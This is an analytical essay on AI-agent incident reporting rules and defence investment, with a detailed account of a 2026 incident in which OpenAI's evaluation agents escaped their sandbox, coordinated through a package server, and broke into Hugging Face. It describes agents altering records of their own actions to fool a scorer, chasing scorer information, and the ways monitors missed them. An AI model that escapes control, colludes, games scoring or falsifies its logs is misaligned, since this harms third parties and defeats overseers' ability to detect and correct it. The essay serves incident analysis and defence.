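The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Once a manufacturer knows of either, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours, counted from the same moment, to send fuller details. Its last report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that these duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the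 Act's full technical requirements take effect in December 2027.

The EU AI Act has a separate reporting rule, Article 73, for serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

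The delay's effect on Article 73 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not directly cover it. But the delayed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73's reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

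Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models accept further deadlines for reporting incidents. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they have two days to report after learning that a model has caused, or may well have caused, serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The law firm BCLP gives the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days.

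Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers only certain serious incidents, so a company whose agent pays a false invoice would normally have nothing to report.

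| Rule | Main deadlines | Starts at | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Awareness | Reporting duties in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | Awareness | High-risk rules delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness | Voluntary |
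| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Discovery | In force |

None of these deadlines penalises a company for taking a long time to detect an attack. Suppose two manufacturers have a severe incident that the Cyber Resilience Act covers:

| | First manufacturer | Second manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise to detection | 1 hour | 200 days |
| Detection to early warning | 30 hours | 23 hours |
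| Compromise to early warning | 31 hours | About 201 days |
| Meets the 24-hour deadline? | No | Yes |

The first manufacturer has broken the rule, although the authorities learned of its incident more than six months sooner after the compromise. A company that monitors its agents closely will also discover, and have to report, more incidents, so the reporting rules alone give it some reason to monitor them less closely. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the Cyber Resilience Act does not require manufacturers to search their older products for problems, although a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period.

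It makes sense to start a reporting deadline when a company becomes aware of an incident, since it cannot report one it does not know about. A deadline that ran from the compromise would often pass before the company discovered the incident. It would also be hard to enforce, because investigators may never establish when a dormant compromise began. Companies have other reasons to detect attacks early, including the cost of the damage and possible lawsuits.

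Lawmakers could address the detection lag more directly by requiring companies to monitor their agents, keep logs for a minimum period, and estimate in each report when the compromise began. They would also need to define awareness carefully. If a true alarm sits unread for three days among thousands of false ones, a company could argue that it became aware only when somebody read it. If awareness required a person to confirm the alarm, a company with too few people to check its alarms would get more time to report. The European Commission has published draft guidance on when a provider becomes aware of an incident under Article 73.

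## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. The incident tested both companies' defences, because OpenAI had to control its own agents while Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder it could not identify.

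The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack programs through specified flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package server that many runs shared. The agents escaped and attacked by exploiting flaws in supporting software and using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online.

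METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most or all of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

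### The warnings before July

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet for the first time. An internal team noticed the message board and the disallowed internet access at around the same time, but agents kept using both.

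OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The model therefore learned in an environment where agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report does not explain this advice.

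The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July and caused an outage. On 5 July, after discovering that agents had administrator access, responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had brought a rebuilt server online, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the server's developer. However, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

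### The escape and the attack

The repair closed the old route, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet by a new route, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined. As with the old "penetrate and patch" approach, fixing the known flaws left others for the next attacker to find.

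Agents set up a new message board later that day. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their own commands there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face cut them off that day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

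OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving its package server, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack, and had found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

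### Detection lag and failure to act

The published times make it possible to measure the lags from several starting points:

| From | To | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New route to the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11 days 12 hours | OpenAI's detection lag for the July escape |
| First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 9 days | OpenAI's detection lag for the attack on Hugging Face |
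| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | The first part of OpenAI's response time |
| First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recorded action, 13 July | 2 days 10 hours | Hugging Face's exposure window |
| Disallowed internet access seen, 26 May | First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | 46 days | Failure to act on a signal |
| Alert traced to the evaluation, 27 June | Package server taken offline, 5 July | 8 days | Failure to act on a signal |
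| Alert traced to the evaluation, 27 June | First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days | Time in which acting on the alert might have prevented the attack |

Although 54 days passed between 26 May and 19 July, a more sensitive detector would not have helped much, because someone at OpenAI had noticed the disallowed internet access almost as soon as it began. The alert of 27 June also came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access. Responders had not yet discovered that access, but they knew the agents were misusing the server.

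The July escape went undetected for more than eleven days. By Schwartau's time-based rule, OpenAI had to notice the escape and stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, which the agents did in just over three days. But the delay in detection resulted partly from the earlier failures. If the leaders responsible for incident response had known about the first message board, they could have looked for a second one when the evaluations resumed.

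The response on 19 July took less than a day, but after the alert the agents still had time to read 956 stored secrets, take control of the machine the package server ran on and create a new administrator account. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing the model would not have removed those keys and code, so OpenAI also had to rebuild the affected systems.

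### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security data and look for connections (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). This system identified a compromise by linking several signals that would have meant little separately. However, *The Hugging Face Incident* (Waizel, 2026) reports that the system did not rate the combined signal as serious enough to bring in the on-call staff quickly. Evron drew the same conclusion in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, after hosting a briefing by the team. Part of Hugging Face's exposure window was therefore also due to a delay in acting on a signal it had already detected.

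The agents' first day inside was a Saturday, and they went from their first command to administrator access in under 13 hours. An operator that waited until Monday to examine a medium-priority alert would have been far too late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, including the preparations outside its network. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

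| Date | Main activity | Recorded actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Escape and setting up remote control | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | Exploring possible targets | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | Reaching the internal network and source code | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

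The agents averaged one action every 11 seconds, a pace a person could match for a while, although not all day and night. This average may understate their speed, because it includes quiet periods and leaves out any actions that Hugging Face could not recover. But the variety of the attack was probably a bigger problem for the defenders than its speed. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the agents tried many paths, most of which failed, and that these failures hid the path that worked. Evron adds that traditional detection systems expect one or two lines of attack at a time, and that legitimate use of an agent platform can look much like an attack.

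The direct harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, though they also took production credentials and four private code repositories. Defences were only part of the reason the harm was small. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done much more damage.

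### Why the evidence was hard to analyse

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, including, according to Evron, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. This required sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face's agents completed the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

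Safeguards against misuse thus slowed the defenders, while OpenAI had switched off the corresponding safeguards for the agents attacking them. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a capable model of their own before an incident, but it does not regard this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. Such access helps if a company arranges it in advance, but applying during an attack may take too long. Wijk and colleagues also could not use GPT-5.6 Sol properly until OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers for them.

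According to SANS, a security training organisation, the records of the attack were full of the agents' musings and scattered benchmark code, and investigators could not tell the code from real malicious software. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. It could reconstruct much of the attack only because it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion.

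Some agents at OpenAI had interfered with the records of their own actions. They believed that an automated scorer would read these records, and worked out how to make one command appear in place of another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All these cases were small tests, and the researchers saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive human investigators. Still, an operator who relies on an agent's transcript to investigate a compromise needs a second record that the agent cannot change.

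The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, and one described a plainly deceptive action without stating that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What other defences might have changed

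The incident happened only once, so claims about what would have prevented it are counterfactuals. Some of them have better support than others.

#### Tighter isolation

If OpenAI had copied the necessary packages into each sandbox and blocked all network connections, the agents would have had no shared server to communicate or escape through. This would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone responded to an alert. A flaw in the sandbox could still have let an agent out. On 9 July, two agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes, but network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet, and it got past them only by going through the package server.

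Tighter isolation can hinder OpenAI's research, some of which requires software packages or web access. It can also accidentally make tasks impossible, and the agent that posted the first note in May was looking for a file it could not reach. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks might therefore have given agents less reason to escape, but it would not have stopped an agent from cheating on a difficult but solvable task.

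OpenAI has since removed the package server from this research environment. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, and does not allow that code any direct or indirect internet access.

#### Separate credentials for each run

The agents built their first message board with a credential that many runs shared, and did not need to exploit a flaw. They could not have built it this way if each run had been given its own credential, with permission to write only to that run's storage. Separate credentials would also have made it easier to trace activity to a particular run and cut off only that run.

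Separate credentials would probably not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents had a new message board by 8 July because they could still leave traces on the server that other agents could see. Separating the runs' storage was therefore at least as important as separating their credentials.

Some agents might have escaped even without a message board, since individual agents found several of the flaws, but the attack would probably have been smaller. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would likely not have reached, even with a long time to work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

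#### Stopping at the first alert

Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended the agents' administrator access sooner and might have avoided the outage, but it is less clear that this would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated and repaired the server a week later, and agents escaped again soon after work resumed. An earlier stop would have protected Hugging Face only if it had led to a more thorough repair or a longer pause.

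The signal of 26 May was probably the better opportunity to close the message board and the route to the internet, because OpenAI had not yet begun training the persistent model. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced this model, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An earlier fix might therefore have changed the model's behaviour as well as its surroundings. This is plausible but uncertain, since the model could have picked up similar habits from other flaws in its training environments.

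#### The production monitoring

OpenAI protects its products with several safeguards that it did not use in these evaluations. One, auto-review, has a second model check risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. In another experiment, the instructions and harness from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

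OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them if the team had acted immediately.

These claims are credible but come from tests on an attack whose details OpenAI already knew. OpenAI does not report how often the monitors would raise false alarms among the tens of thousands of agents in such an evaluation. False alarms are harder to avoid in ExploitGym because its legitimate tasks also consist of attacking software. Production classifiers would have flagged this assigned work too, and blocking it would have defeated the purpose of the test. Monitoring chains of thought also depends on models writing down what they intend, and later models might not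 discuss their cheating as openly as the agents in July did.

Responders would also have had to handle an alert better than they handled the one on 27 June. OpenAI therefore now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.

#### Decoys and earlier contact

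SANS recommends decoys such as fake credentials and servers, since agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. No legitimate program has a reason to use a fake credential, so an alarm triggered by its use is much more likely to indicate a real attack than an alarm from an ordinary detector. Decoys would probably have worked well against this attack, because the agents collected and tried every credential they could find. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research environment.

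The companies might also have made the link up to three days sooner if they had compared technical evidence when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they took over more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

### OpenAI's case for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that organisations should never assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

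Like combined detectors, combined controls let far fewer attacks through if they fail independently. Three controls that each stop nine in ten attacks let through one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three. OpenAI's sandboxes and network restrictions were separate controls, but both let the agents connect to the same package server.

Detection was not fully independent either. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to disable the tool, but agents that can obtain such credentials may be able to interfere with later alerts. Independent controls therefore need separate credentials and administrators as well as different detection methods.

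Human decisions can also undermine technically independent controls. The alert on 27 June worked, but staff decided to let the agents continue. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run. It will also have its own agents regularly test whether security controls still work as its systems change.

### Outside assessments

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, agree with OpenAI about the main events but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026), the company's first account, says the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly wanted information about the scorer. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included such a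 check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Hiding the solutions more securely would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The investigators also found that the attack ended only partly because of Hugging Face's response. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including several of the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time, and the investigators do not know why. Activity had already fallen a good deal when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, so the attack might have gone further if the others had not stopped the day before.

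OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response. Wijk and colleagues therefore did not assess the decision on 27 June, the signal of 26 May or the delay until 19 July. The public account of these events comes mainly from OpenAI, which acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing the report.

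Evron is more pessimistic about built-in protection than OpenAI is, and argues that a sandbox and ordinary permissions will not stop an agent. The evidence is mixed. Sandboxes did fail, but many of the permissions that agents exploited were broader than necessary, and narrow permissions sometimes stopped them. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent took over a Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials for the worker's machine, but could not use them to read the wider system's secrets.

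In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the incident with the Morris Worm, an experimental program that got out of control and spread across the early internet in 1988, and argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A prosecution could be difficult because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the attack is harder to treat as an unforeseeable accident because OpenAI had known since May that its agents could reach the internet without permission.

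## Whether to invest in advance or learn from attacks

Tighter isolation from the start would probably have protected Hugging Face, and a better response to OpenAI's early warnings might have too. Few operators can afford every defence, so most have to decide how much to spend in advance and how much to hold back until attacks show where it is needed.

The economic papers on the subject call defenders proactive if they invest before attacks and reactive if they invest afterwards. These labels don't quite match the distinction between proactive and reactive defences, because an operator who learns from an attack may respond with a proactive defence, such as removing a permission. "Planner" and "learner" are less confusing names for the two kinds of defender.

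### The case for design first

The argument for spending most of the budget on design has four premises:

1. Compromised agents can do harm faster than anyone can respond.
2. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
3. Many deployments share the same flaws, so a new attack can hit a lot of operators before any of them learns from it.
4. Designers can foresee the likely attacks well enough to build against them.

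Speed, irreversible harm and shared flaws make it damaging to wait for attacks. But spending in advance is better only if designers can predict well enough where the money is needed.

#### Speed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. According to Futurescot, the NCSC also envisions defensive "blue" agents that would detect and contain breaches at machine speed, which would remove much of the attacker's advantage.

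Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot rely on this yet. Martin (2026) reports his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as malware making contact from inside the target, but a defensive action often gives no such signal. Defenders also act on live systems, so a bad firewall rule can cause the same outage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

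His point is weaker for small steps such as holding a single tool call, which a harness can do easily and reverse. But even instant containment shortens only the response time, which was just one hour in the invoice example. So the premise about speed holds wherever detection is slow, however good the automated response is.

#### Irreversible harm

A critic could reply that operators can reverse most of what agents do. On this view, irreversibility is a reason to put strict limits on a few actions, such as sending customer data outside the company, but is little help in deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

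The critic's reply seems mostly right, because an operator who can list the worst actions can protect those first without treating every action as equally dangerous. Defenders of the premise correctly point out, though, that the line is hard to draw in advance, since even a reversible action can have lasting effects.

#### Shared flaws

CPO Magazine reports that three software flaws accounted for 29 of the incidents in which the NCSC became involved. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers have concentrated on widely used products because building an attack on a flaw costs about the same however many people use the software. Agents that share a model or a harness are attractive targets for the same reason.

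But sharing also helps defenders who learn from attacks, because one victim's discovery can protect everyone else. Suppose an attacker hits 100 companies in a day and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing that day. The chance that none of them notices is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, compared with 9 in 10 for an attack on a single company.

This reply is weakest in assuming that companies detect attacks independently. Companies that run the same agent may also run the same detector, so an attack that evades it once may evade it everywhere. Even if one company notices the attack, it has to tell the others, and the supplier has to produce a fix before the attacker reaches them. Shared flaws therefore favour designing defences in advance mainly where the victims also miss the same attacks or don't disclose them.

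#### Foresight

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) provides the best recent evidence that defenders can foresee attacks. It examines a rise since September in attacks by people who use AI agents to break into systems. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

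However, these attacks hit ordinary networks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they targeted organisations' internet-facing services. The similar incidents that CISA handled in the United States affected government agencies and critical infrastructure. Good practice for such networks is well established, and suppliers can patch most known flaws. There is no patch for prompt injection, so the NCSC's finding may not apply to attacks on agents.

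The finding could also soon be out of date. The NCSC says current attack tools are noisy and warns that later ones may be stealthier. On 1 December it told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. That test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Even on ordinary networks, defenders can know about a flaw without knowing whether attackers will use it. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Zhuo and colleagues argue that current methods find flaws in advance but struggle to predict how attacks will happen. A security team that has time to fix only some of the flaws it knows about still has to choose which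 ones to fix.

Agent designers can partly avoid this problem by predicting the harm instead of the attack. For example, they can withhold the key to the payroll database from the agent. This works less well when the harm comes from an ability the agent needs.

Together, the premises make a good case for limiting fast or irreversible actions in advance. The case for spending the rest of the budget in advance is weaker, because the operator may spend it defending against attacks that never happen, and unnecessary restrictions make the agents less useful.

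### A model of learning from attacks

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove that, under certain conditions, a defender who learns from attacks eventually does almost as well as the best defender who invests in advance, even when the learner starts with no knowledge of the system's flaws or the attacker's aims. This result challenges the assumption that investing in advance always works better.

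They represent a system as an attack graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the assistant's mailbox", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting state. Each state has a reward, which is its value to the attacker, and the payoff of an attack is the sum of the rewards along its path.

The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the edges. Spending on an edge makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. Some edges have a larger attack surface, which means there is more to defend and the same money achieves less. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a corridor, where a wider corridor needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. For each attack,

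cost = sum, over the edges in the path, of (budget on the edge / attack surface of the edge)

return on attack = payoff / cost

The defender tries to keep this return low enough that the attacker gives up or chooses another target. Barth and colleagues prove similar results for an attacker's profit, which is payoff minus cost.

Suppose an attacker can email an assistant that reads a mailbox and makes payments. The first edge, with an attack surface of 2, gives control of the mailbox, which is worth 3 to the attacker. The second edge, with an attack surface of 1, leads from the mailbox to the payments, which are worth another 6. The defender has a budget of 6.

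| Budget on mailbox edge | Budget on payments edge | Return from taking only the mailbox | Return from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | Unlimited, because the attack is free | 1.5 |

A rational attacker chooses the highest return available, so the defender does best with defence in depth, splitting the budget evenly to limit the attacker's return to 2. If the mailbox were worth nothing, the defender would do best to spend the whole budget on the payments edge, where the attack surface is smaller. Both patterns appear in security practice, which is some evidence that the model describes real choices reasonably well.

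#### How the learner moves the budget

The attacker and defender play many rounds. In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are, but never learns the rewards.

The learner gives each edge a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. After each attack, the weight of every edge on the attacker's path grows:

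new weight = old weight × (1/β)^(1/attack surface)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the learner reacts. If β is 1/2 and an edge has a surface of 1, each attack doubles its weight. Suppose there are three such edges, A, B and C, and the attacker uses A three times:

| Attacks on A so far | Weights of A, B and C | Share for A | Share for B and for C |
|---|---|---|---|
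| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% each |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 50% | 25% each |
| 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 67% | 17% each |
| 3 | 8, 1, 1 | 80% | 10% each |

If the next attack uses B, the weights become 8, 2 and 1, and A's share falls only to 73%. The learner uses all the earlier attacks, unlike a security team that moves everyone onto the latest incident. A β close to zero would cause the same mistake, putting nearly the whole budget on one edge from the latest attack.

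In this example, the defender knows about all three edges from the start. In Barth and colleagues' version for hidden edges, the defender spends nothing on an edge until an attacker has used it. The first attack on each edge therefore costs the attacker nothing, but the theorem below still holds.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Barth and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed defence, the single division of the same budget that would have worked best against the whole series of attacks. This is a demanding comparison, because a real planner would have to find that division without seeing the attacks. They prove that

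attacker's return against the learner / attacker's return against the best fixed defence ≤ 1 + α

for any gap α above zero, provided the number of rounds is at least

84.5 × (1 + 1/α)² × S² × ln(n)

where n is the number of edges and S is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the starting point. Each return covers all the rounds, so it is the attacker's total payoff divided by the total cost.

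With ten edges and a total entry surface of 1, a gap of 10% requires

84.5 × 11² × 1² × ln(10) ≈ 23,500 rounds

Other gaps require very different numbers:

| Gap between the learner and the best fixed defence | Sufficient number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 780 |
| 50% | 1,750 |
| 10% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2 million |

Doubling the entry surface would multiply each of these numbers by four. That many rounds is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a learner may get close much sooner, but no learner can avoid this kind of growth in every case. Barth and colleagues show this with an attacker who picks between two edges at random each time. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, yet one edge will by chance come up more often than the other. A planner with hindsight would have spent the whole budget on that edge. When the gap between the learner and this planner is small, halving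 it takes about four times as many rounds.

The guarantee also requires increasing edge weights more slowly than by doubling them. With ten known edges of surface 1 and 23,500 rounds, the recommended β is about 0.986, so each attack raises an edge's weight by 1.4%. The attacker would have to use the same edge about 260 times in a row to raise that edge's share from 10% to 80%. An operator could react sooner by choosing a smaller β, but would lose the guarantee against an attacker who exploits quick reactions.

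#### When the planner guesses wrong

Choosing the best fixed defence requires knowledge that real planners often lack. In a star-shaped graph, for example, ten edges lead from the starting point to ten different states. The edges might represent ten tools through which an attacker could misuse an agent. All ten edges have the same attack surface, but only one leads to anything the attacker wants.

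A planner who knows which tool the attacker will target can spend the whole budget defending it. A planner who doesn't know has little choice but to spread the budget evenly across all ten tools, so the attack costs a tenth as much and the attacker's return on that cost is ten times higher. If the planner spends the whole budget on the wrong tool, the attack costs nothing. A defender who learns from attacks doesn't need to predict what the attacker wants, because the attacks reveal it, and can gradually move the budget to the right tool.

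Planners can also misjudge how an attacker measures success. Suppose one target is worth 1, another is worth 10, and the defender has a budget of 9. If the planner thinks the attacker wants profit, the best plan is to spend all 9 on the more valuable target, so that the attacker would make a profit of 1 from either. But the less valuable target then costs nothing to attack, so an attacker who wants the highest return on effort gets an unlimited return from it. A defender who learns from attacks can use the same rule for both kinds of attacker.

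Real attackers may also overlook a flaw. A software company that finds five equally severe flaws might sensibly divide its repair work evenly, while a defender that learns from attacks would put more work into whichever flaw attackers use.

### Whether agents meet the conditions

Barth and colleagues say that learning works this well only if the defender can survive each attack and reallocate the budget without penalty. They also assume that the defender observes every attack.

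#### Surviving each attack

Learning from attacks is a poor defence against a catastrophic one because, as Barth and colleagues concede, there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson. Whether an attack on an agent could be catastrophic depends on the agent's permissions. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to send will rarely cause a disaster, but an agent that can delete both a database and its backups might cause one the first time it is attacked. Operators can often limit the possible damage. For example, a daily payment cap may turn an attack that would ruin a company into one it can survive and learn from.

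The theorem limits the attacker's return but not the defender's losses. An agent that wipes a disk by mistake gains nothing, so its return on attack is zero however much damage it does. The guarantee therefore helps little against agents that exceed their authority when no attacker is involved, and raising the cost may not discourage them as it would a criminal.

#### Moving the budget

Operators can move some defences more easily than others. They can change a tool's permissions in minutes and assign reviewers to a different kind of request the next day. But a company that rebuilds its agent around CaMeL cannot transfer that work to its payroll system when attackers change targets. Chismon's point about live systems also applies here, since each change to a working agent may break something and needs approval.

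Barth and colleagues also assume in their model that spending raises an attacker's costs steadily and never closes an edge completely. They think this is realistic for a whole company, where new flaws keep appearing. With agents, however, an operator can sometimes close an edge for almost nothing by withholding a credential the agent does not need, and there is no reason to wait for an attack before doing that.

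#### Observing every attack

Agents probably fit this condition worst. Suppose that the attacks on A in the three-edge example are noisy, while another attacker uses B unnoticed. After three attacks on A, the learner has followed its rule and cut B's share of the budget from 33% to 10%, so the undetected attack now takes less than a third of the effort it did before. An attacker who understood this could even stage noisy attacks on one edge to draw defences away from another.

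Detecting an attack is also not enough if the defender misidentifies the path it took. An accountant who finds a false payment may not know whether the account number came from an email, a poisoned memory or a summary. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 closed the route its agents were known to have used, but the agents soon found another. The model allows for this because a new edge appears once an attacker uses it, but only if the defender can survive the attack that reveals it.

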